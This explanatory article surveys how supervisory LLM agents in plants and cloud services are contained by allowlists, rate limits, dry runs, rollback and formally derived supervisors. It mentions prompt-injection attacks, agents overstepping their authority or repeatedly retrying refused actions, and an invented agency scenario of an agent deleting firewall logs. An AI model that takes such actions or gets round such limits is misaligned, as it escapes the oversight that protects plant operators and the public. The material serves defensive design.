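# Sandboxing supervisory AI agents: allowlists, rate limits, dry runs and rollback as containment measures

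## What supervisory agents do and how four measures bound them

A supervisory agent is an AI agent that issues commands to lower-level automatic controls or to software services, usually without a person approving each one. It might change the target temperature of an office building's cooling system, or restart a data-centre server that is running short of memory. Most such agents now run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and an LLM can misread a situation or act on false information. Engineers limit the damage with four measures that predate LLMs: a list of permitted commands, caps on how fast anything may change, a trial run before the real action, and a way to undo the action afterwards. How much these measures can limit the damage depends on the agent's position in the system it commands.

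### The layers of an automated plant

The basic unit of industrial automation is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a loop that starts with a sensor measuring, for example, the temperature of the air leaving a duct. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value, and signals an actuator such as a valve or a motor, which moves the temperature back towards the target. The loop repeats after milliseconds or minutes, depending on the process, without checking whether the setpoint is sensible.

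The level above chooses the setpoint. In a refinery or power station, a supervisory controller sends setpoints to the field controllers and collects data from them. Human operators watch on a screen and can change the setpoints themselves. A supervisory agent takes over part of that work. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of decision at this level. The agent may change the plant's operating mode or the route material takes through it. Or it may leave the low-level loops as they are and adjust a few setpoints, for instance cutting throughput instead of demanding more cooling. A fault often requires a new mode first, then new setpoints.

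The protective system is independent equipment, separate from both levels, that shuts the process down when a safety limit is reached, regardless of commands from the agent or the ordinary controls. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants typically use a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate from the other controls, according to NIST, though some newer versions exchange data with them. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) sets out the order of precedence for a simulated chemical plant: the agent's request modifies the ordinary controllers' commands, the protective system can override the result, and the equipment responds as far as its condition allows. For example, the protective system can command a vent to open fully, but a blocked vent will still not pass enough gas. A shutdown may avert an accident,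 but it stops production, so the other measures mostly need to act well before the process reaches its safety limits.

Engineers often number the layers by the Purdue model, from field devices at level 0, through local controllers at level 1 and supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, to business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places typical uses of LLMs at the business levels. Agents that write setpoints work at lower levels and are still uncommon. In *Agentic AI in OT* (2026), Krans and Idzikowski, two engineers at an industrial automation company, judge that most industrial deployments only monitor the plant and notify people. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026),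 a review of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, describes LLMs acting alone only on low-stakes tasks, such as adjusting settings for occupants' comfort.

### The counterpart in software

Software services can be controlled in a similar way. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, an operator declares a desired state, such as how many copies of a program should run, and automatic controllers keep adjusting the machines to match. The desired state serves as a setpoint. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), describes how an agent working above these controllers can restart a program, move it to another machine, give it more capacity, patch it or return it to an earlier version.

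Microsoft sells an agent of this type, Azure SRE Agent, to its cloud customers. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the agent responds to an early-morning memory alert by checking the memory readings and looking for recent code deployments. It finds that a restart fixed the same symptom before and proposes another. The agent waits for a person to approve the restart if it is in review mode, but goes ahead and reports afterwards if it is in autonomous mode. Permissions are set separately and determine whether the agent can reach the resource at all. The agent also works with Microsoft's database services, where a wrong change can be much harder to undo than a restart.

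The comparison with a plant does not extend to the protective system. The closest equivalent in the Azure documentation is the management lock, which an administrator can place on a resource to block changes, but a lock does not bring a failing service to a safe state. As in industry, few agents in the research literature can change anything. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 LLM systems for service operations and found two that could, both within narrow limits.

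### The sandbox and the four measures

A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts which files, networks and systems an agent's actions can reach. The idea is older than AI agents. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* dates from 2000 and concerns untrusted programs such as the small applets that web pages used to load. Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts having a person supervise what an agent does with having engineers limit what it is able to do. Sandboxes take the second approach and are meant to cap the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has.

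Supervisory agents are hard to sandbox because their job is to change something outside the sandbox. A perfectly sealed agent would be safe but unable to do its job, so the sandbox must let some actions through. The four measures govern which actions get through and what happens afterwards.

An allowlist is a list of permitted commands, targets or destinations, with everything else refused. Older documents call it a whitelist, and NIST describes the policy behind it as "default deny all or allow by exception". A blocklist refuses only what is on it. Azure SRE Agent combines the two, since an administrator can grant it a role limited to specific actions and the product blocks delete commands whatever its role. Drawing up an allowlist takes care. Anthropic argues that each entry is best understood as a grant of capability, covering everything someone could do through the permitted destination.

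A rate limit caps how often, how fast or how far an agent may change something within a given time. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, use several such limits at once on a working air-drying plant at a Korean research institute. They cap the size of a single step, the change within an hour and the cumulative change, and require a wait between changes. A cap on step size alone would let a string of small steps add up to a large change. Slowing the agent down also gives people more time to notice problems. CISA warns that when AI acts directly on the controls, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

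Allowlists and rate limits both act when the agent issues a command. They are usually implemented in a safety layer, which is code outside the agent that checks each command and accepts or refuses it. An instruction in the agent's prompt only influences what the agent tends to do, whereas code that the agent cannot edit applies the same test however the agent arrived at its request. Under suitable assumptions, such code can also support formal guarantees.

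A dry run tries out a proposed action, in a simulation or as a preview, before it is carried out. A preview may only list what a command would change. A fuller trial uses a digital twin, a computer model of a particular plant that predicts the effect of an action. (*The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the term more widely, for virtual representations that also serve monitoring and control.) Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, puts such a trial between an LLM and a simulated distillation column. The LLM can propose new setpoints every five minutes, a copy of the simulation tries them out, and a rule-based check of nine constraints admits or blocks them before the lower controllers act. Trials of software changes can be more literal. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced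 Multiscale Planning* (2026) runs candidate repairs in a replica of the affected computers before anyone applies them to the live ones. Both kinds of trial are reliable only to the extent that the copy matches the original.

Rollback, the last of the four measures, returns a system to an earlier state after an action has gone wrong. It requires a sound earlier state, which is one reason CISA advises operators to establish and maintain a "known good state". Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service whose new release slowly fills the memory. A restart helps briefly, but rolling back the release removes the cause. Even then, the service has not recovered until response times and queues are back to normal, and customers who abandoned their orders in the meantime may never return. When an action cannot be undone, operators can only compensate for it with a new action that offsets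 it, such as a refund after a payment. Physical plants rely more on compensation because quickly restoring an old setpoint does not reverse overheating that has already occurred.

### One setpoint change from start to finish

Joo and Kim describe a plant that supplies dry air to a test chamber. A chiller sends cold water through a coil, which cools the air, and the air cools the chamber. Suppose the chamber is too warm and a supervisory agent proposes a lower setpoint for the chilled water. The command checks below come from Joo and Kim's safety layer. The dry run and the rollback are added for illustration.

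The dry run comes first. A digital twin starts from the plant's current readings, applies the new setpoint and simulates what happens next. If the simulated chamber settles in its target range and nothing else drifts out of bounds, the proposal goes on to the next check. If the simulation predicts that the coil will freeze, the proposal goes back to the agent, which can suggest a smaller change or call a person.

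Next the safety layer checks that the chilled-water setpoint is on the list of points the agent may write during this run, and that the new value is within the permitted range. Then it checks whether a person has written to the plant recently, presumably to keep the agent from overriding an operator mid-task. Last, it applies the rate limits, which cap the size of the step and the total of recent changes, and require a minimum time since the previous change. A command that fails any of these checks does not reach the chiller.

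This command passes. The safety layer writes the value, reads it back to confirm that it took effect, and records the command. It also records commands it refuses. The ordinary control loop then moves the chiller towards its new target. The protective system has not been involved so far, and it would respond to a dangerous condition in the same way if an operator had typed the number.

Now suppose the chamber sensor was faulty and the air becomes too cold. Rollback restores the old setpoint, but this is itself a command, and the designer has to choose how to route it. If it goes through the same safety layer, the waiting time that restrained the agent can also delay the repair. If it takes a separate route, the plant has a second write path that needs its own limits. Even after the setpoint is restored, the chamber takes time to warm up, and any experiment that depended on a steady temperature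 has to start again.

### Two harms and three sources

An agent can do damage with a command that is on the allowlist, within range and within the rate limit if the command is wrong for the plant's current state. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that limits on a setpoint do not guarantee that the process will stay within safe limits. A range is fixed in advance, usually for one setpoint at a time, while the condition of the equipment keeps changing. Similarly, in software, a permitted restart can do damage if it happens at the busiest hour of the day.

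Exceeding authority is a different harm, in which the agent accesses a system or uses a command without authorization. This can happen without disrupting the process. An agent that restarts a stalled pump with an engineer's login may have saved the day's production, but containment has still failed. Allowlists and sandboxes mainly address this harm. For commands that are permitted but disruptive, dry runs show some of the effects in advance, rate limits slow the damage, and rollback repairs what it can.

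Anthropic's scheme for security risks to agents gives three sources for either harm. The first is user misuse, which includes carelessness as well as malice. For example, an operator in a hurry may tell the agent to bypass a tedious check. In the second, the agent itself takes a harmful action that no one requested, either by mistake or because it has found an unexpected path to its goal. The third is an outside attacker, who may break into the surrounding software or use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a maintenance log. A limit outside the agent has the advantage that the source hardly matters. The safety layer refuses an unlisted command whether it comes from an operator, the model or an intruder, but it also lets a permitted command through from any of them.

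### What each kind of evidence can show

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from untested proposals up to controlled comparisons in live operation, and hold that only such comparisons establish an outcome. Evidence on the four measures is unevenly spread across these grades. Theory shows what follows from its assumptions, and official guidance records what agencies recommend. In simulated plants, researchers can repeat the same fault with and without a check, including faults that no owner would allow on real equipment, but simulations omit some real conditions. Tests on working equipment include unreliable sensors and people who intervene, but usually consist of a small number of cautious runs. Operators of software agents can report on everyday use at scale, though they are often describing their own products. A research prototype can show that a rollback method works on the tasks its designers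 chose. Incident investigations can prove that a boundary failed, but they provide little evidence of how often boundaries hold.

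## The case in theory for limits enforced outside the agent

Theory can show that a limit holds whatever the agent proposes, provided that certain assumptions about the surrounding system are true, whereas a trial shows only how the agent behaved in the situations someone thought to test. This reasoning predates language models. In the 1970s computer scientists studied how to run a program they did not trust, and in the 1980s control engineers worked out which commands to refuse in a system that partly moves on its own.

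### Running an untrusted program

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Ordinary access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but it has to see the data it works on and might pass them to its owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem and listed ways the data could leak. The program could leave a file for its owner or send a message to another program. It could also encode information in the bill for its services, or in the load it puts on the computer, which other programs can observe.

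Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which a confined program never calls another program. He judged this impractical because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. He instead proposed that a confined program may call another only if that program is trusted or also confined. The operating system must then be trustworthy, so its designers must list and block every channel through which information could escape. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. As an easier alternative to blocking a channel, he proposed capping how much information it can carry, much as a rate limit caps how quickly an agent can make changes.

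Lampson's reasoning about leaked data also applies to physical effects, which are a plant owner's main worry. A supervisory agent can affect the plant by writing a setpoint, by calling a program with wider permissions than its own, or by sending advice that an operator follows. To limit these effects, a designer has to find all such routes.

Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for access controls. One of these, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. An agent that tunes cooling setpoints doesn't need permission to stop pumps, and without that permission it can't stop one by mistake or under an attacker's control.

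Saltzer and Schroeder also held that a system should refuse access by default, because people are more likely to notice the resulting mistakes. If a designer leaves a legitimate command off an allowlist, the agent cannot do its job and somebody soon complains. But a dangerous command missing from a blocklist goes through, and in normal use nobody may notice.

Complete mediation means that the system checks authority for every access to every object. The rule extends to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, so a rollback command needs checking as much as the change it reverses. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check to save time, since the permission may have changed.

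Another of the eight principles is to keep the mechanism small. A flaw that opens an unwanted access path does not show up in everyday use, so engineers have to find it by inspecting the code line by line. They can inspect a few hundred lines of code that compare a command with a list. Nobody can inspect a large language model that way, which is a good reason to enforce the limit outside the model.

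These principles came from experience rather than proof. Attempts to break into many general-purpose systems of the time had all succeeded, and nobody had a method for building a large system without flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore offered the principles as warnings, meaning that a design that violates one should be reviewed again.

### Why every effect has to pass the check

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, apply the older ideas to AI agents. They treat the LLM as an untrusted user and the software that runs the agent as the kernel, the part of an operating system that grants or refuses access. Written instructions to the LLM cannot replace the kernel's check, because text that the LLM reads later can override them. The check also needs to run with higher privileges than the component it restrains. Pirch and colleagues found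 that the file controls of all four agents they examined lacked this separation.

Complete mediation matters because a limit cannot constrain effects that bypass it. Suppose a safety layer lets an agent change a chiller's setpoint by at most half a degree an hour, but the agent's account can also log in to the chiller's maintenance page, which has no such limit. The half-degree limit then does not bound the worst the agent could do, and tightening it to a quarter of a degree would not change that.

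A sandbox makes the limit effective by closing the routes around it. Network rules can let the agent connect only to the safety layer, which can hold the only credentials that the chiller accepts. Effects that pass through people are harder to block. If an operator types in whatever the agent recommends, the command reaches the plant under the operator's authority, and the limits on the agent never apply.

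### Events a supervisor can refuse and events it cannot

Complete mediation ensures that every command is checked, but it does not determine which commands to refuse. A fixed list does not account for the state of the plant. In 1987 the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published a method for deriving the correct refusals from a model of the system.

The model consists of states and the events that move the system between them. The supervisor here is the program that checks and restrains the agent. An event is controllable if the supervisor can prevent it, as it can with most commands. Events it cannot prevent, such as a pump failing or a person rejecting a request, are uncontrollable. In each state the supervisor permits some controllable events and disables the rest, but it cannot force any event to happen.

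The designer marks certain states as forbidden and looks for a set of states, *K*, in which the supervisor can keep the system. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, require *K* to be closed under uncontrollable events. With *E*ᵤ(*x*) for the uncontrollable events that can occur in state *x*, and δ(*x*, *u*) for the state that follows when event *u* occurs, the condition is:

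*x* ∈ *K* and *u* ∈ *E*ᵤ(*x*) ⇒ δ(*x*, *u*) ∈ *K*

No event that happens on its own can take the system out of *K*, so the supervisor only has to block commands that would.

In a simple example, a tank has a heater and a cooling pump, and the heater must never be on while the pump is stopped. An agent can ask to start the heater, which is a controllable event, but the pump can fail at any time, which is uncontrollable. For simplicity, the pump never restarts.

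| State | Heater | Pump | If the pump fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | running | goes to C |
| B | on | running | goes to D |
| C | off | stopped | no change |
| D (forbidden) | on | stopped | no change |

The calculation starts with every state that is not forbidden: A, B and C. It removes B because a pump failure there leads to D, and no supervisor can prevent that failure. It keeps A because a pump failure there leads to C, which is still in the set, and it keeps C because no uncontrollable event leads out of it. The result is *K* = {A, C}, so the supervisor must refuse to start the heater even while the pump is running. A simpler rule, "do not start the heater when the pump is stopped", would allow the command in state A, and the tank would overheat if the pump later failed.

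A supervisor that never permits heating is safe but cannot do the job. The theory therefore adds a second requirement, called nonblocking, which says that from every reachable state some permitted sequence of events must finish the task. If the task is to heat the tank, no supervisor satisfies both requirements. Refining the agent's permissions will not help, so the equipment has to change. Suppose an engineer installs an interlock that cuts the heater's power when the pump stops. A pump failure now leads from B to C, so *K* becomes {A, B, C}, and the supervisor can allow heating while the pump runs.

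The calculation always finds the largest set that meets the requirements. Engineers call the resulting supervisor maximally permissive because any other safe and nonblocking supervisor refuses at least as much.

### A certified harness for language-model agents

In an October 2026 paper, Gu and Zhu apply this theory to the software between an LLM and its tools, which they call an execution harness. Their example is a software-release agent that plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, gets a person's approval and deploys the result. They are concerned about prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction to deploy at once.

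The harness tracks the agent's progress with a Petri net, a diagram in which places hold marks and an action can occur only if the marks it needs are present. An approval puts one mark in a place and a deployment removes it. If no approvals exist at the start, the number of marks left is

unspent approvals = approvals given − deployments made ≥ 0

so deployments can never outnumber approvals. A database entry reading "approved" would not achieve this, because a program could read it any number of times. The mark can also carry a digital fingerprint of the approved software, which prevents the agent from spending it on a different version.

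The harness executes a proposal only if it passes four checks. The proposal must name a known action, and a validator must accept its details, for instance by comparing them with an allowlist. The marks that the action needs must be present, and a supervisor computed by Ramadge and Wonham's method must permit the action in the current state. The last two checks use only the named action and the marks, so persuasive wording does not affect them.

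Gu and Zhu prove that their supervisor keeps the net out of every forbidden state for every possible sequence of proposals and outside events. The proof assumes nothing about the LLM, so it would hold even if an attacker completely controlled the LLM. A second theorem extends the result from the net to the real system under four assumptions, and for each one they describe how the system could become unsafe if that assumption did not hold.

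| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The net matches the real system at the start | The net holds an approval that nobody gave |
| Each real step matches the step recorded in the net | The harness records the deletion of a live database as the deletion of a test copy |
| Every unsafe condition counts as a forbidden state | Nobody listed leaked credentials as forbidden, so the harness permits the leak |
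| Every consequential action and outside event goes through the harness | The agent reaches the deployment service directly, or an incident halts all releases and the harness never learns of it |

A sandbox can keep the agent from bypassing the harness, but it cannot ensure that outside events are reported to the harness. If an event arrives that the net does not allow for, the harness stops accepting proposals and calls a person. An unreported event triggers neither response. Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness check with the source directly, for example by looking for a halt on releases just before it admits one. They consider translating the LLM's text into a named action the most error-prone step in practice.

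Gu and Zhu's most useful result concerns the deployment process. In the original design, once a rollout starts, the infrastructure completes it without further commands. If an incident halts releases midway, the new version still goes live during the halt, just as the tank overheats when the pump fails. They calculated that no safe supervisor could permit any deployment. They then split the rollout into a staging step and a publishing step, which the supervisor can refuse, and this made deployment possible. This model had only 32 reachable states. The number can grow exponentially as a model becomes more detailed, and they leave methods for large systems to future work.

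They also ran a simulation, with 10,000 episodes at each rate of injected instructions from zero to one half. A script replaced the LLM. It usually proposed the correct next step, but it proposed immediate deployment when an injection struck and occasionally proposed a legitimate step too early. Without any check, about 15 per cent of episodes ended in an unauthorized deployment even with no injections, because the script sometimes deployed too early. A simulated classifier that caught 70 or 90 per cent of injections did no better in that case, since there were none to catch. With the harness, there were no unauthorized deployments at any injection rate and the script completed every task, though the harness rejected about 1.5 harmless proposals per episode.

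The zero follows from the design, since the net never allows a deployment without an approval mark. The simulation adds an estimate of how many refusals this rule causes, but that estimate depends on a script that moves on to the next step after a refusal. No incident occurred in any episode, so the simulation did not test the supervisor's ability to look ahead.

### What a refused agent does next

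In Ramadge and Wonham's theory, a disabled event does not occur. An LLM whose action is blocked gets an error message and may propose a different action or the same one again. Each attempt requires another run of the model, and Gu and Zhu show that these extra runs change which supervisor is best.

In their example, an agent can finish a task directly or first enter a state that is safe in itself but in which it tends to request a forbidden action. The agent proposes to enter that state with probability *a*, and once there it makes the forbidden request with probability *b* at each attempt. The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent enter and refuses the forbidden requests, so the task takes 1 + *a*/(1 − *b*) model runs on average. Under a stricter supervisor that refuses entry, it takes an average of 1/(1 − *a*). If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.99, as it might be when a planted instruction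 keeps repeating, the averages are 51 runs under the permissive supervisor and 2 under the strict one. With a budget of 20 runs, the agent would fail the task about 41 per cent of the time under the permissive supervisor and almost never under the strict one.

So refusing early can interfere with the agent less than refusing late. For the release agent, the harness should require the security scan before the tests if the probability that the agent will request deployment as soon as the tests finish is above 43/60, or about 72 per cent. Designers have to estimate such tendencies, and a bad estimate can greatly increase the average number of runs, from 2 to 100 in one of Gu and Zhu's cases. But a bad estimate cannot make the supervisor unsafe, because the refinement only adds refusals.

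These averages assume that a refusal does not change the agent's behaviour, but a real LLM may adapt, persist or give up. The safety proof does not depend on this assumption, but it does not cover the validator either, and retries give any fallible check more chances to err. Suppose a validator wrongly accepts one harmful proposal in a thousand. If the errors are independent, an agent that makes a hundred harmful proposals has almost a 10 per cent chance of getting one through. A cap on attempts is therefore useful even where each attempt looks harmless. Refusals also reveal where the limits lie, which is one reason Gu and Zhu have the harness hide the list of actions it would currently admit.

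### A simple controller in reserve

Saltzer and Schroeder treated refusal as the safe outcome, since a file that nobody opens does no harm. But a physical process continues after a refusal. If a reactor is heating up and the safety layer rejects the agent's clumsy attempt to cool it, it will keep heating. Refusal by default is therefore safe in a plant only if something else keeps the process stable.

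In the Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify runs the process most of the time. A simple controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly stands by. Switching logic monitors the process and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the process back to safety. The handover point therefore has to lie some way inside the safety limit.

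Suppose a chamber must never exceed 30 °C and the switching logic checks it once a minute. The complex controller can raise the temperature by up to 0.5 °C between checks. After the simple controller takes over, the temperature may climb by up to another 2 °C before it falls. The switching logic must therefore hand over to the simple controller if the temperature is 27.5 °C or more at any check. If it is just under 27.5 °C at one check, it will be below 28 °C at the next, and the peak will stay below 30 °C.

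This argument depends only on the behaviour of the simple controller and the fastest possible rise in temperature. An LLM could therefore replace the complex controller without affecting the guarantee, as long as it could not heat the chamber any faster. Some performance is lost because the handover will sometimes interrupt a complex controller that was about to correct itself. The figures must also remain accurate. If dirt on the cooling coil increases the overshoot from 2 °C to 4 °C, the handover comes too late.

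Supervisory agents usually leave the ordinary control loops running, which provides some of the same protection. Du and Chan (2026) recommend this arrangement in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of LLMs in control systems. The LLM adjusts targets and constraints every few seconds or minutes, while a fast controller with proven stability acts within milliseconds. If the LLM is slow or fails to answer, the fast controller keeps using the last value it received.

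A wrong answer from the LLM then acts as a disturbance to the fast controller. When the LLM's chosen value is off by δ, the resulting error in the control signal is at most *L* × |δ|, where *L* is the controller's sensitivity to that value. If the process can tolerate disturbances of that size, it should stay near its target, with a deviation that grows with the LLM's error and with the time between its decisions. Du and Chan describe this as a template for designers, not a theorem, and they consider the general lack of stability proofs for such systems the field's central open problem.

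Unlike Gu and Zhu's theorem, the template requires a bound on how wrong the LLM can be, and nobody can derive one from the model itself. A range check in the safety layer can provide this bound. If the chilled-water setpoint must lie between 6 °C and 12 °C, no choice can be wrong by more than 6 °C. Engineers can then work out, without understanding the LLM, whether the plant can tolerate an error of that size.

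### Events and effects that the model omits

All of these guarantees apply to a model of the system, and the tank example shows why the model will always omit something. Heating became permissible once an interlock was added, but interlocks can fail too. If the designer adds "the interlock fails" to the list of uncontrollable events, state B can again lead to an overheated tank, so heating is no longer permissible. A second interlock would have the same problem. If the designer included every conceivable failure, the plant would never be allowed to run, so the model has to leave out some failures that seem rare enough. The proof then covers only a plant in which those failures do not occur, and its value depends on the designer's judgment about what to leave out.

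Gu and Zhu's net controls which actions happen, in what order and how often, but it does not check their effects. For example, it does not detect malicious code in an approved patch or a secret in a permitted message. In a plant, a similar net could ensure that every setpoint change has its own approval, but it could not determine whether 6 °C will freeze the coil today. To predict that, the designer needs a physical model such as a digital twin, and the guarantee then depends partly on the model's accuracy.

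Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that designers who concentrate on the protection mechanisms alone can come to trust the whole system too much, especially when a mechanism is "logically impossible to defeat". They explained that security is a negative requirement, and that proving nothing unauthorized can happen means showing that someone anticipated every possible threat.

None of this favours moving the limits into the agent. The agent may also fail to anticipate an event that the designers overlooked, and trusting its judgment means making an assumption about its behaviour on every input it could receive. An external limit relies on assumptions about wiring, credentials and rates of heating, which engineers can examine one at a time. The more serious objection is that an external limit cannot recognise a justified exception. In an emergency that nobody modelled, the safety layer may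 refuse the right command. The plant then needs a person who can act outside the agent's limits, or a protective system that does not depend on them.

### What official guidance asks for

Government agencies have responded to the same gaps with advice on people, testing and fallback arrangements. In December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance on operational technology that asks operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. Where AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies want defined points for a person to step in, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a separate sensor. They also write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

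The agencies prefer network designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back in. This suits their worked example, a program that predicts when a machine will need maintenance. But an agent that writes setpoints needs a path into the plant, and for that case the guidance recommends only that any new connection go through the operator's existing approval process and gateways.

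Testing should begin on purpose-built equipment, where rough simulations allow quick repetition. It should then move to realistic non-production systems, including real hardware, and reach the working plant only after sufficient testing elsewhere. Operators should also set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. This fallback resembles the Simplex architecture, although the agencies do not explain how to calculate a threshold that leaves enough time to recover.

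Six agencies from five countries wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a later document on agents in general that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. Much of it restates the principles of 1975. It recommends that agents have minimal permissions and use only tools on an approved list. The system should check permission at each use, because an attacker can exploit an approval granted at start-up. Agents should stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. They should not be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs.

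The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to extend an agent's autonomy step by step. Adjusting the temperature of an office might qualify as such a task, but supervising a refinery would not. The document also recommends rollback, but mainly of the agent itself, which operators should be able to restore to an earlier version that they know behaves well.

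This advice rests on expert judgment. The CISA guidance is voluntary, and its sample assessment of an AI project is fictional. The agencies illustrate the later document with invented scenarios. In one, an agent that installs security patches also deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider asked it to. No measurements show how much any of the recommended controls reduces accidents. The two documents are also not independent confirmation of each other, because all six agencies behind the later one worked on the earlier one.

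Some of the recommendations still have theoretical support. The case for checking every action is that a limit cannot restrain an action that bypasses it. No comparable argument shows that human oversight will work, and the agencies themselves warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant without it.

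## Experiments with dry runs in simulated plants

A dry run in an accurate simulation can show whether a command suits the plant's current condition, which a list of permitted commands with fixed ranges cannot do. Since 2025, overlapping teams at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg have tried dry runs with agents that respond to faults, such as a clogged pipe or a failed pump.

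Agents need checking most when something unusual happens. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, tested GPT-4o on 100 control decisions from a modular production system. The model chose the right command in every routine case but in only 41 per cent of exceptional ones, such as a missing part or a failed sensor. Training on recorded examples raised its accuracy in exceptional cases to 100 per cent, but no such examples exist for faults that have never happened.

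### The propose, simulate, validate and retry loop

The loop starts when monitoring software detects a fault. The LLM receives the plant's current state, the suspected fault and some facts about the equipment, and proposes an action. A simulation applies the action to a copy of the plant that has the same fault. A validator, usually ordinary code, then compares the outcome with fixed criteria, such as whether temperatures stayed within limits and how long the recovery took. If the action passes, it is applied to the real plant. If it fails, the LLM gets the reason and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. If they all fail, control should go to a fallback, such as a shutdown procedure or a human operator.

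*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* compares simulation with rule checks against a list of the plant's equipment and permitted operating modes. A rule check can confirm that the named pump exists and that the plant can move from its present mode to the proposed one. It needs almost no computation, so the agent can retry many times. But it would accept a temperature setpoint that the cooling system, already at full power, cannot reach. A simulation would catch this error, but it takes longer and leaves time for fewer retries. The feedback therefore has to specify which limit the action breached, by how much, and on which actuator.

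The fallback for when retries run out is easy to neglect. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety system that takes over at that point, but the algorithm published for the experiment sends the last proposal to the plant anyway. This did no harm in a simulation, but on real equipment such a check would only delay a bad command.

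### Results on small simulated plants

Gill and colleagues tested the loop on a simulated plant in which liquid from three tanks flows in turn into a fourth. A pipe clogs, and the right response is to increase the power of the central pump. Given a plain-text description of the plant, GPT-4o took all 15 expected actions correctly and needed one retry. Given a description in simulation code, it missed three pump actions and needed six retries. The smaller GPT-4o mini took 12 or 13 correct actions and needed six to ten retries.

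In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested how much retries help. They drew 180 random diagrams of operating modes and asked LLMs for a route from a faulty mode to the normal one. A checker followed each route and reported any forbidden step. GPT-4o's first route was valid 80 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the diagram, and it always found a valid route within five retries. On the largest diagrams, the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B succeeded 25 per cent of the time at first and only 30 per cent after five retries. Models often proposed the same route again after being told to avoid it.

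Retries thus seem to correct slips more than misunderstandings. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, found the same pattern in a simulated chemical reactor. When the cooling valve stuck almost closed, GPT-4.1-mini found acceptable setpoints in all ten runs, after about two retries on average. GPT-4o-mini did so in four runs, and none of its retries succeeded. Across three reactor faults, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. On a version of the mixing plant, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51.

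These success rates measure the agent's performance more than its containment. In the reactor tests, Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure whenever the fallback took over, even if the plant kept operating. A plant owner worried about a disruptive agent would count a run as a success if the validator rejected every bad proposal and the fallback kept the plant going.

### OperAItor's plant, commands and faults

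OperAItor, which Vyas and Mercangöz published in November 2026, compares several ways of checking the same agent in a larger test. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor, then separates the acetone from the leftover isopropanol in a distillation column. The model has 113 variables, eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pumps, each with a standby. Its protective system has eleven interlocks, six of which stop the plant. The chemistry is partly invented, so the results describe this simulator and not real acetone production.

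When the readings depart from normal operation, a diagnosis step ranks the possible faults and a database supplies facts about the equipment involved. The LLM then proposes a plan of up to three commands from a short allowlist:

- change the setpoint of one of the eight control loops, within a fixed range
- change the rate at which fresh isopropanol enters the plant
- start a standby pump
- operate auxiliary equipment, such as emergency cooling or an extra hydrogen vent
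- do nothing

The agent can also acknowledge alarms and ask to reset certain interlocks, but it cannot retune the controllers, write directly to a valve or change a protective limit. The software enforces these restrictions in every version of the experiment, including the one with no further validation. OperAItor therefore measures what other checks add to an allowlist with range limits.

The agent faces 20 scenarios: ten single faults, seven pairs and three triples. The faults include failed pumps, a leaking drum, a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low, and a condenser that loses most of its cooling. The first fault starts at minute 10. Without an agent, the plant stops in 18 of the 20 scenarios. In those 18, the faults last until at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped, so an agent cannot succeed by waiting for them to clear.

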